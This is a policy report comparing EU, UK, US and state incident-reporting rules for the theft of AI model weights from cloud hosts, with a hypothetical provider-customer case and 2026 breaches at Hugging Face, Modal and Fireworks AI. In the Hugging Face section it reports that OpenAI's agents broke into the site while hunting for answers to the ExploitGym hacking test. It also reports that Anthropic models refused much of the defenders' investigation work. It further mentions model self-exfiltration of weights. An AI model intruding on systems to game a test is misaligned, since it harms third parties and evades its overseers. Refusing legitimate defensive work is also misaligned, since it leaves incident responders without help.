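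The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines a significant incident for cloud providers and similar companies. Two of the tests for cloud services, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 7*, concern outages. An incident counts if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if availability is limited for over an hour for more than 5% of its EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. A separate test covers a suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of data related to the service. It sets no minimum number of customers, so the theft of one file from one customer should be enough.

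Some general tests apply to both cloud providers and other digital companies. According to Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive*, an incident is significant if it could cost the company more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower, or if it could lead to the exfiltration of trade secrets. The trade secrets test covers only the reporting company's own secrets, so the theft of Linden's weights from Harrow would not meet it. The cloud tests reduce the importance of this gap because they apply even to an incident that meets none of the general ones (Mayer Brown, 2024).

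Suppose Harrow comes under NIS2. Under the regulation's preamble, a company is aware of a significant incident once an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain that one has occurred. If Harrow reached that point at noon on March 5, when its staff locked the technician's account, the early warning was due by noon on March 6. Its contract with Linden required no notice until noon on March 22, so the CSIRT could have known 16 days before Linden did. If Harrow became reasonably certain only on March 19, when it confirmed the copying, the gap would be two days.

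### What NIS2 requires providers to tell their customers

NIS2 requires a provider, "where appropriate," to notify the recipients of its services, without undue delay, of significant incidents likely to adversely affect "the provision of those services." Harrow could avoid notifying its customers by deciding that notice was not appropriate, or by pointing out that its storage service never slowed down. The contract terms in DORA, the EU's law for financial firms, have much the same weakness.

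Another duty in NIS2 may help customers more. When a "significant cyber threat" may affect customers, the provider must tell them what they can do about it and, where appropriate, describe the threat itself. If this had been in force when Storm-0558 was using Microsoft's signing key, Microsoft would fairly clearly have had to advise the customers it could identify as exposed. A customer can act on a stolen key or an unfixed flaw, but Linden can do little once somebody has copied a file of weights, and Harrow could argue that it had no remedy to communicate.

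The authorities may also inform the public, or require the provider to, when disclosure is in the public interest. They can order a provider to warn customers whom a significant threat may affect. Linden might learn of the theft this way, but only if an official who had never heard of Linden decided that disclosure mattered more than the harm to Harrow's reputation.

The arguments for sending early reports only to the government support a delay of only a few days in telling the customer. A provider knows little after 24 hours, and its first theory may be wrong, as Microsoft's was about Storm-0558. Companies may also be franker with an agency that offers help, and under NIS2 the mere act of notifying does not increase a company's liability. By the time of the final report, the provider should know roughly what happened, but NIS2 still doesn't require it to give the customer a version.

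The Commission has proposed two sets of changes, neither of which would close this gap. Its Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would create a single channel for incident reports, which Chambers sums up as "report once, share many." It would not change the thresholds, deadlines or addressees in NIS2, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures*, published on January 20, 2026, would amend NIS2 itself, mainly to clarify which country supervises whom and to simplify compliance. Freshfields' *EU cybersecurity package* describes new questions about ransomware, such as whether the victim paid and to which cryptocurrency wallet. The answers would be more useful to the police than to a developer whose weights were stolen without a ransom demand.

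### Britain's customer-notice clause

Britain left the EU before NIS2, and its rules were still based on the older European directive when the government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. The bill would extend those rules to data centers and to companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and tighten reporting for cloud providers. A provider would have to send its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre an initial notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72.

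The provider would then have to take reasonable steps to identify which of its British customers the incident was likely to harm, and tell them as soon as reasonably practicable. The notice would have to describe the incident and explain why the provider thought that customer was at risk. In making that judgment, the provider would have to consider the confidentiality of customers' data as well as disruption to the service, so a theft that didn't disrupt the service would count.

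The bill comes closest of these general laws to what Linden needs. The provider could not decide that notice was inappropriate, and it would have to explain what the incident meant for that particular customer. Customers would still come last, because the duty to them follows the 72-hour report. The bill also sets no deadline in hours, so a provider could take a long time over its "reasonable steps."

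The clause covers only customers in the United Kingdom, so a British AI company would benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI have offices in London, but if the American parent signed the cloud contract, the provider could argue that its customer was in San Francisco. Parliament can leave much of the detail to later regulations, so a provider would not owe these notices as soon as the bill became law.

### CIRCIA and the American rule still under review

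Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. The act requires a "covered entity" to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. These requirements bind no one until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final one. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CISA also missed a target of May 2026.

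The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a post on the law firm Wiley's website, noted that the draft was not public and that the White House had cleared many rules within a few weeks. This one was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The review can last up to 90 days, to December 30. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

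Under the 2024 proposal, CIRCIA would cover any company in 16 critical-infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet specific criteria. An executive at the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that this would mean about 316,000 organizations. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the proposal would cover the big cloud providers and probably the largest AI developers. Many companies want a narrower rule. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that some urged CISA to drop the size test at public meetings in June 2026. CISA made no promise, but without that test some hosts and developers might not be covered.

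CIRCIA's reporting trigger suits stolen weights better than the bank-incident rule's, which depends on disrupted service. Under CISA's proposal, a "substantial loss of confidentiality" is enough by itself to require a report. CISA's examples include a large theft of data, an intruder's persistent access to a system, and even brief access to privileged credentials. Harrow would probably have had to report the takeover of its technician's account by noon on March 8, without waiting for proof that anyone had copied a disk. A stolen password that nobody has used to get in would not normally require a report.

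The proposal also requires a covered company to report when an intruder gets at its data through a compromise of its cloud provider, however little was taken. The company need only reasonably believe that the provider was the source. CISA wants these reports to see how far a provider's breach has spread, since the effect on each customer may be small while the total is large. Linden, if covered, would therefore have to report Harrow's breach to the government, but nothing in CIRCIA requires Harrow to tell Linden about it. Fein and his colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, recommend that companies rewrite their contracts to require prompt notice from suppliers, so Linden would again have to negotiate a clause with Harrow.

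### Who may read a CIRCIA report

The U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* limits federal agencies' use of these reports to purposes such as identifying threats, responding to a specific risk of serious harm and prosecuting the intruders. The public cannot obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests. With some exceptions, regulators may not punish a company based solely on what it reported, and reporting does not waive trade-secret protection.

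CISA must review each report immediately and, where it can, send out anonymized warnings with technical details that would help others spot the same intruder. It must also pass reports to other federal agencies within 24 hours. But when it shares information with infrastructure companies or the public, it must conceal who reported the incident. Linden's security staff might therefore read a bulletin about a cloud provider that had lost control of a technician's account without knowing that the provider was Harrow.

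Congress had a reasonable motive for this secrecy, since a company that expects its report to reach its competitors, customers and regulators will write as little as it can. Secrecy does little harm to a victim whose loss is visible, such as a hospital whose computers have stopped, but it does much more to a customer whose file an intruder has copied, because that customer may never find out.

Linden's lawyers also could not demand a copy of the CIRCIA report or use it as evidence in a lawsuit. The same protection covers any document a company writes solely to prepare such a report, but not the logs behind it. Under the proposal, a reporting company would have to keep logs, communications and other evidence about the incident for two years, according to Poireault. Harrow could no longer let its remaining records of the intrusion expire after ten days. For a developer trying to establish months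 later whether an intruder read its weights, this requirement may be the most useful part of CIRCIA.

Companies worry more about the overlapping rules than about the secrecy. A company need not report to CISA if it already sends another agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable and CISA and that agency have agreed to share reports. In its 2024 proposal, CISA did not identify any existing rule that qualified. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said in late September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

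### California, New York and the theft that hurts nobody

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most capable systems. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

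California's definition of a critical safety incident includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model "that results in death or bodily injury." If a thief copies Linden's best model in March and sells it, and Linden finds out the next day, this clause does not require Linden to report the theft, because nobody has been hurt. If a buyer then uses the model in October to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, Linden must report within 15 days of discovering the incident. California would learn of the theft in October at the earliest, and only if somebody connected the death to the stolen model.

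The legislature may have wanted to spare the state many trivial reports, since "unauthorized access" could include an employee opening a folder by mistake. A duty to report actual thefts of frontier weights would produce few reports, though, because such thefts must be rare. The act does require the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but the public may not learn if those protections fail.

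The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, had a broader trigger. It listed "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. A developer would have had to report such an event within 72 hours if the event provided demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties or enormous financial damage. The theft of a model good at designing weapons would very likely have qualified even if nobody had yet been hurt.

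Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, keeps the 72-hour deadline and sends reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It adopts most of California's definitions, apparently including the requirement that a theft of weights result in death or injury before it must be reported. Developers will therefore have to report sooner under New York's law than under California's, but they probably won't have to report more thefts.

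### The European code's five-day report

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published in July 2025, is the only one of the three AI texts that clearly treats a theft of weights as reportable before it harms anybody. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights," which also covers a model copying itself out. They must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of becoming aware of the breach, updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved it, and a final report within 60 days after that.

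Like any other signatory, Linden would have to report to the AI Office. It hears from Harrow at noon on March 22 and has until March 27 to report, 22 days after Harrow's staff found the intruder. If Harrow had sent its early warning under NIS2, a national CSIRT would by then have known for three weeks. NIS2 does not list the AI Office among the bodies to which a CSIRT must forward such reports, so the AI Office, the part of the EU's administration responsible for dangerous models, could be the last to hear of the theft.

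Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code, and Meta refused to. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules. The companies signed as developers, though several of them also rent computers to Anthropic or OpenAI. Amazon has promised to report a theft of its own models' weights, but the code doesn't require it to report a theft of Anthropic's.

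### When the host stays silent

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the code apply to the company that trained the model, so they don't cover a provider that only rents out machines. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters, but mostly to identify their customers and to be able to shut down a training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

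In each case, a developer's deadline to report starts only when it learns of the incident, so Linden breaks no law by not reporting if Harrow's silence keeps it from knowing. Suppose Linden finds its model running on a stranger's website. It could tell the AI Office or CISA that somebody had copied the weights, but little else. On its voluntary reporting form, revised in November 2026, CISA asks whether an incident involved malware, deception of staff, hacking or an insider, according to Mascellino. Linden could not answer, because the evidence would be in Harrow's logs, and it might not even know which of its hosts the weights were copied from.

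The AI Act gives developers an argument for requiring breach notice from their hosts. Article 55 requires the companies behind the most powerful models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure." When another company owns that infrastructure, a developer can hardly comply without knowing about break-ins there. A developer could make this argument to a reluctant host during contract negotiations, though the act does not oblige the host to agree to a notice clause. If the host does agree, regulators could reasonably ask to see the clause.

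Congress has not filled the gap either. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compared three proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, with evaluations of advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. Their main provisions concern what models can do and when companies may release them. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, but an evaluator at Linden would see no more of Harrow's logs than Linden does. The bills for new investigation boards, also not enacted, would help explain a breach afterwards but would not make a provider tell its customers about one.

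The table shows who would hear of a theft of weights from a cloud provider under each set of rules.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Does the customer learn? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 (EU) | The provider | The national CSIRT or authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Only if the provider thinks notice appropriate or an authority intervenes |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK), as introduced | The provider | Its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Yes, if it is in the UK and likely to suffer harm, after the 72-hour report |
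| CIRCIA (US), final rule pending | The provider, if covered | CISA | 72 hours | No; CISA's warnings conceal the provider's name |
| CIRCIA (US), final rule pending | The customer, if covered | CISA | 72 hours | It must already know |
| SB 53 (California) | The developer, if the theft leads to death or injury | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | It must already know |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | The developer, apparently on the same condition | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | It must already know |
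| Code of practice (EU) | The developer, if it has signed | The AI Office | Five days | It must already know |

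## FedRAMP's one-hour rule and its replacement in 2026

The American government both regulates cloud providers and rents computers from them, and as a customer it has long had better terms than Linden could get. For years, a provider that wanted federal agencies as customers had to report even a suspected intrusion within one hour. In April 2026, FedRAMP, the program behind this rule, acknowledged that most providers hardly ever sent it a report, and it published a replacement that June.

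The White House budget office set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022, according to GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.) An independent assessor tests a service against a common list of security controls, and any agency can use the results. The General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, runs the program.

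### One hour from the first suspicion

FedRAMP's *Incident Communication* sets out the old rule. A provider had one hour to report any suspected or confirmed incident involving an actual or potential loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, starting when its security team or IT department identified the incident. It had to notify FedRAMP, the agencies' security contacts and any customers who might be affected, as well as CISA if the incident seemed to involve a type of attack on CISA's list. It then had to send daily updates until it had recovered, and a final report on the cause, its response and the lessons learned.

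Harrow's staff noticed an intruder in a technician's account at noon on March 5. Under this rule, Harrow would have had to warn its federal customers by 1 p.m. that day, but its contract gave it until March 22 to tell Linden.

Few providers seem to have followed the one-hour rule. In *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*, a draft published for comment on April 8, 2026, FedRAMP wrote that most certified providers "rarely notify FedRAMP of an incident." It blamed the old procedures, which it called broad and often unclear, and conceded that nobody had consistently enforced them.

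FedRAMP gave no figures, and some providers may have told their agency customers without telling FedRAMP. But the old rule covered suspected intrusions and ordinary outages, which every large service has, so a provider that reported almost nothing was almost certainly breaking it. Providers underreported partly because the rule was so broad. A security team that investigates dozens of alarms a day, most of them false, will not send a federal report about each one. Weak enforcement probably mattered more. FedRAMP could escalate against a provider that failed to report but had no duty to check, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment On Overhaul To Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) pointed out.

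### What a provider must report now

FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on June 24. The section on incidents, *Incident Evaluation and Communication*, requires a provider to report an incident if it has exposed or altered agencies' data, or is likely to. Providers now post outages on a status page that agencies can check.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) interprets "likely" as narrower than the old "potential." This is surely right, and the difference matters most early in an investigation. If an intruder has taken over an account that can open agencies' disks, a loss of data is plainly possible, but the provider may not yet have the facts to judge whether it is likely. FedRAMP's glossary (2026) defines "likely" only as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context."

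The provider next estimates how badly the incident will affect agencies, using a five-step scale called the Potential Agency Impact N-rating (PAIN). The rating depends on the severity of the effect and the number of agencies affected.

| Likely effect on customers | One agency | More than one agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal: some users notice an inconvenience, such as a slower service | N1 | N1 |
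| Narrow: exposure of an extremely limited amount and type of federal data, or a loss of service for some users for under 12 hours | N2 | N2 |
| Disruptive: exposure of large amounts or many types of federal data, or a loss of service for many users for under 24 hours | N3 | N4 |
| Debilitating: exposure of most federal data on the service, or a loss of service for most users | N4 | N5 |

A provider that doesn't know an incident's effect must assume it is debilitating. It may also skip the rating, but must then treat the incident as N5. Both defaults remove a reason to avoid learning the effect, a reason that Harrow's contract with Linden gives the provider.

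The scale measures how much data an intruder reached, not how valuable that data is. If an intruder copied one short file with the names of an agency's informants, the provider would probably rate the theft N2. FedRAMP reasons that a provider can't know what its customers' files mean, so it should report what it can measure and let the agency judge the harm. That is sensible, but such a scale would also tend to underrate the theft of model weights, which may be a single file among millions.

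The deadline depends on the rating and on the service's certification class. Class D replaces the old "High" level, for systems where a breach could be catastrophic, such as those of the emergency services. Class C replaces "Moderate," and Class B replaces "Low." Class A is new and is for providers working toward a higher class.

| Class | Rating | First report, after evaluation | Updates, at least every | Final report, after recovery |
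| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | N3 to N5 | 15 minutes | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| D | N2 | 1 hour | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| D | N1 | 1 hour | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| C | N3 to N5 | 1 hour | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| C | N2 | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 business day |
| C | N1 | 1 business day | 1 business day | 1 business day |
| A and B | N3 to N5 | 6 hours | 1 business day | 3 business days |
| A and B | N1 and N2 | 1 business day | 1 business day | 3 business days |

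For Class A, the first report and the updates are only recommendations.

### Harrow's intrusion, rated and timed

Suppose Harrow's service is in Class C and the new rules already apply to it. Its staff find the intruder at noon on March 5 and lock the technician's account. By 5 p.m. they know that the account opened disks belonging to two agencies, so they conclude that the intruder probably read federal data and they must report the incident. The disks hold large amounts of data, but far from most of the federal data on the service. The incident has a disruptive effect on more than one agency, which makes it N4.

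Harrow's staff finish the rating at 5:30 p.m., so the first report is due by 6:30 p.m. They must then send updates at least every six hours through the night. If Harrow were in Class D, the first report would be due by 5:45 p.m. If the intruder had opened only a few of one agency's files, the rating would be N2 and Harrow would have until 5:30 p.m. the next day.

The first report must include as much as Harrow knows about what happened and when, the rating and the reasons for it, the types of federal data involved, the recovery plan and the agencies it thinks are affected. The updates add the root cause and indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses that customers can look for in their own logs.

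Even with a one-hour deadline, Harrow's report comes five and a half hours later than the old rule required, because the hour now starts only when the provider finishes its evaluation. Providers must evaluate incidents "promptly," but FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) says that a provider that regularly waits days before evaluating an incident does not violate the procedures. If Harrow put off its evaluation until investigators confirmed the copying at noon on March 19, it could report two weeks later than the old rule required and still meet its deadline.

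FedRAMP expects agencies to police this. The report must give the times of detection and evaluation, so an agency would see the two-week gap and might switch providers. That could worry a small provider, but an agency that has all its email with Microsoft can't switch over one slow report.

The final report has a similar weakness. It is due within hours of the provider resolving the incident and completing its recovery, but finding out what an intruder copied can take months. A provider that considers an incident resolved once the intruder is out and the service is running could send its final report before it knows what was copied.

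### What changed between April and June

FedRAMP accepted comments on the draft until May 12, including some from trade associations. It responded to them by theme in its outcome notice, without identifying who had made each comment.

Many commenters thought the draft deadlines were too short. FedRAMP replied that providers should have software that sends notices automatically, and then shortened several deadlines further. For Class D providers, the limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 for an N4 incident and from an hour to 15 minutes for N3. The N3 limit also fell from six hours to one in Class C and from 12 hours to six in Class B. FedRAMP added that a well-built Class C or D service should effectively never have an N4 or N5 incident. It compared N5 to "a hundred-year flood" and gave as examples administrators' accounts being used to destroy a service from within and, in 2026, an AI agent with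 far too many permissions.

Others asked when the clock started, and FedRAMP clarified that it started when the evaluation ended. It also made the rating optional, with N5 as the default, so that a provider could run every incident through one automated process, and it added the list of likely affected agencies to the first report. Some commenters had confused the draft with the pending CIRCIA rule, perhaps because FedRAMP had called the incidents "federal reportable." FedRAMP renamed the incidents and said the two schemes were unrelated, so a provider may eventually have to report one intrusion under both.

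The largest change from the draft was to make agencies, rather than providers, responsible for notifying CISA. Commenters had argued that a provider can't tell how much an incident matters to an agency's work. FedRAMP agreed, and gave the example of a provider that reports the theft of all its federal data when the data turns out to be copies of public information.

This change spares CISA some false alarms, but a provider, unlike an agency, can see across all its customers, as Microsoft could in 2023. Under the new rules, FedRAMP will get the provider's list of affected agencies, while CISA will have to work out the extent of an incident from whatever each agency sends.

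### Reviewing providers that report nothing

FedRAMP must now review providers' incident procedures periodically, and a lack of reports can prompt a review. If a provider doesn't know the rules or hasn't put proper procedures in place, FedRAMP will request a corrective plan and allow three months to carry it out. After that it may revoke the certification. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board had asked for special FedRAMP reviews after very serious incidents, whereas this power is aimed at providers that seem to have no incidents.

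Every certified provider must also send a quarterly report that either lists its reportable incidents or attests that there were none. This may do more than the reviews to get incidents reported, because under the old rule a provider could leave an incident unreported by doing nothing, whereas now someone would also have to sign a false report. The threat of revocation is less convincing for the largest providers because agencies could not easily do without them.

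The new rules have applied since July 4, 2026 to services seeking certification through 20x, FedRAMP's newer, more automated route. They become mandatory for other providers on January 1, 2027, but those already certified through the older route, the great majority, have a grace period until June 1, 2027. So no one will be able to tell whether providers report more than they used to until well into 2027.

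### What agencies do with a notice

A notice is useful only if the agency that gets it knows what to do next. GAO examined eight cloud systems, two each at the State Department, the Transportation Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. It found that only three of them, both of Transportation's and one of State's, had complete procedures for handling incidents. GAO warns that the sample is too small to represent the whole government.

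For seven of the eight systems, the agency had procedures to ensure that its provider reported incidents promptly. At least in this sample, then, missing agency procedures can't be the main reason providers didn't report incidents. The gaps were in agencies' preparations for responding to reported incidents. State had no documented procedures for coordinating with the provider of one system, and SBA's incident plan was unsigned. VA had no procedures for testing its response for one system. Its officials said the vendor had run a test in October 2025 but gave GAO no evidence.

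GAO found that plans for coordinating with the provider and CISA were incomplete for three systems. This gap was minor when providers had to notify CISA themselves, but now CISA may not learn of an incident if an agency doesn't pass on the notice.

VA also could not show that it collected or reviewed audit logs for either of its systems, and SBA could not do so for one of its systems. An agency without these logs can't check a provider's account of an incident against its own records. GAO made 12 recommendations and lists all of them as open. VA agreed with its five and promised action by November 2026, State neither agreed nor disagreed, and SBA did not comment.

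### Whose data the rules protect

FedRAMP defines federal customer data as material that an agency or its authorized users supply to a cloud service, and the mandatory notices go only to "federal entities." Linden is not a federal entity, and its weights are not federal customer data. If the intruder opened only Linden's disk, Harrow might have nothing to report under these rules. If the intruder also opened the two agencies' disks, the agencies would know by 6:30 p.m. on March 5, and Linden would still be waiting for its notice on March 22.

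The old rule was a little more generous because it counted other FedRAMP-approved cloud companies among a provider's customers. An AI developer whose own approved service ran on an approved provider's machines could have argued that the provider owed it notice within an hour.

The new rules leave such a developer one possible way to learn of an incident. FedRAMP has a wider category, "all necessary parties," which can cover companies that the provider has agreed to include, and it recommends including other cloud companies in most cases. The June rules called for providers to post incident reports where these parties could read them, but FedRAMP made that posting optional on November 2, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

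A developer therefore benefits only if its provider chooses to notify all its customers. That would take little extra work, since software that can alert 20 agencies in 15 minutes can alert 20,000 companies. But after the Midnight Blizzard theft in 2024, Microsoft did not notify some private customers until almost three months after federal agencies had received their instructions. Large providers also run separate cloud regions for government work, so an intrusion into the region where a developer keeps its weights may not affect federal data.

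When Linden next negotiates with Harrow, it should borrow the most useful parts of the rules, which are the duty to assume the worst when the effect is unknown, the updates every few hours and the indicators of compromise. The deadline should start when Harrow's staff first find the intruder, as it did under the old rule, not when Harrow finishes its evaluation.

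## Breaches of AI hosting companies in 2026 and the notices customers received

FedRAMP's deadlines serve federal agencies, so a private company whose host was breached in 2026 learned only what its contract promised or what the host chose to tell it. The best-documented cases involve firms younger than Amazon or Microsoft. Besides Hugging Face, these firms are Modal, which runs developers' programs on demand, and Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for companies that don't want to manage the chips themselves.

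### Hugging Face and Modal in July

On July 16, a few days after detecting the intrusion by what turned out to be OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face told its users about it in a blog post, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The post described unauthorized access to some internal datasets and to several credentials that the company's services used. Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected any customer's or partner's data, and it promised to contact affected parties directly "as required."

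The finding about tampering mattered to people who download models from the site, because an altered file could harm them. A company that keeps unreleased weights in a private repository worries instead that somebody read them. Private repositories are customer data, so on July 16 Hugging Face could not yet rule that out. The words "as required" also left it unclear whether Hugging Face would notify a customer if no law or contract covered the stolen file.

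Customers had little information to help them search their own records. Fortune (2026) reported that eight days after the post, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had given the exact date of the attack, which customers needed to identify suspicious uses of their access keys. The agents were looking for the answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym, which gave them little reason to copy customers' models, though they might have opened many folders while searching.

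According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's investigators first tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but the models refused much of the work on safety grounds, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The investigators also had OpenAI, which owned the intruding agents, as a source, something victims almost never have. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done on Hugging Face's network, separately from METR's study of the agents' behavior.

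The agents had launched the attack from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that Modal ran for a customer. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, said the customer had set up an interface that let anyone on the internet run code there, and that Modal's platform "wasn't compromised" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If so, this was the customer's breach, like the Snowflake thefts.

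Bubna's public statements addressed who was at fault, but not what the customer would most want to know, such as whether the agents had read anything the customer kept in the sandbox. The customer's identity was also uncertain. Axios reported a link to CyberGym, an earlier hacking test by the Berkeley researchers behind ExploitGym, but one of them, Jingxuan He, told Bloomberg he did not know who had set up the sandbox.

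### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks was founded in 2022 and has more than 10,000 customers. They use it to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can also fine-tune these models by training them further on their own data. Fireworks stores the weights of the resulting private models.

On October 6 Fireworks found that an intruder was using its internal credentials. The intruder had gained access to settings that a limited number of customers supplied to evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Those settings included secrets, mainly keys and tokens for other companies' services. Fireworks published its first bulletin on October 9. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

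In the second intrusion, on October 23, attackers broke into another cloud provider, which hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used that access to run a program on those machines, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

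Fireworks published an updated bulletin on November 9, after hiring Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. One of the most detailed accounts of it is in Chinese, by 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. The intruder had accessed:

- the names, descriptions and creation dates of items in customers' accounts;
- billing addresses, invoices, balances and records of usage, but no payment card numbers, which Fireworks does not store;
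- for a small number of customers, secrets, parts of datasets and incomplete model weights.

Fireworks said it had told the affected customers. It temporarily disabled self-service dataset uploads and downloads for some services and warned that the investigation might find more.

Fireworks blamed the first intrusion on a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models, a trade known as LLMjacking. The victim is billed for the buyers' usage. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google and Mandiant have seen fraudulent charges pass $100,000 in a day and reach $1 million at some organizations. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), a newsletter article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, connects the attacks on AI hosts to Anthropic's efforts to stop rivals from training models on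 its models' answers. Presumably people whom Anthropic shuts out will pay for somebody else's login. The article also lists recent breaches at Lightning AI, another AI development platform, and at Railway, a hosting company that lost users' keys.

This kind of thief wants keys more than weights, so the group is less likely to use the stolen models. That does not help a customer find out where its files went.

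### What "incomplete model weights" could mean

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights. Fireworks' second bulletin comes close to documenting one, because Fireworks itself acknowledged that an intruder had accessed customers' weights. These were probably fine-tuned versions of open models, and nothing suggests that a frontier developer's weights were involved. 杨 describes the weights as leaked, but access alone does not establish that the intruder copied them.

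"Incomplete" could mean at least two things. 杨 uses a word for "unfinished," which suggests models still in training. If a training run saves copies of the model along the way, a late copy may be almost as good as the final one. The intruder might instead have reached only some of a finished model's files. Half of a secret model's files would normally be of little use, but if the model was fine-tuned from a public one, a thief could fill the gaps with the public model's weights and might get something that partly works. An affected customer would need to know which files the intruder opened, what stage of training they came from and whether the files left Fireworks' network.

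Accounts also differ on which intrusion gave access to the weights. Bloomberg said it was the first, while Cornelißen (2026), in the German article *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, said it was the second. Bloomberg's version seems likelier because David also lists the weights among the findings about the first intrusion.

The difference matters to customers who read the October 9 bulletin. If Bloomberg is right, the intruder may already have reached the weights when Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to models, and customers waited a month for the correction. If Cornelißen is right, the first bulletin may have been accurate, but a customer who relied on it and left a model in place could have lost the model two weeks later. Microsoft's January 2024 assurances about Midnight Blizzard had the same problem.

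### From Fireworks to Notion's users

Notion makes software for notes and shared documents. It used Fireworks to run open models in its product and to sort users' AI chats by subject for a feature called Insights. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives dates for most steps in the chain of notice.

| Date | Who learned something | What they learned | What they could not yet know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
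| October 24 | Fireworks | An intruder had reached its development machines through its cloud provider | Which customers' files the intruder had opened |
| November 2 | Notion | Intruders had accessed a small set of its data, which turned out to be invented test data | Whether they had also accessed real users' data |
| November 6 | Notion | They might have accessed customer data | Whose data, and how much |
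| November 8 | Notion | The final set of affected data, which included chat transcripts | Who now had the transcripts |
| November 9 | Affected Notion customers | Their chats were in the data, and they should replace any passwords or keys they had typed into them | Who now had the transcripts |

The first link, between the cloud provider and Fireworks, is the least documented. Accounts of the bulletin do not name the provider or say whether it warned Fireworks or Fireworks detected the intruder itself. The provider could presumably see which of its machines the attackers had accessed, but it had no way of knowing that one of them held files from Notion, with which it had no contract. Fireworks knew whose files it stored but depended on the provider to explain how the intruder got in, and Notion could see neither company's systems.

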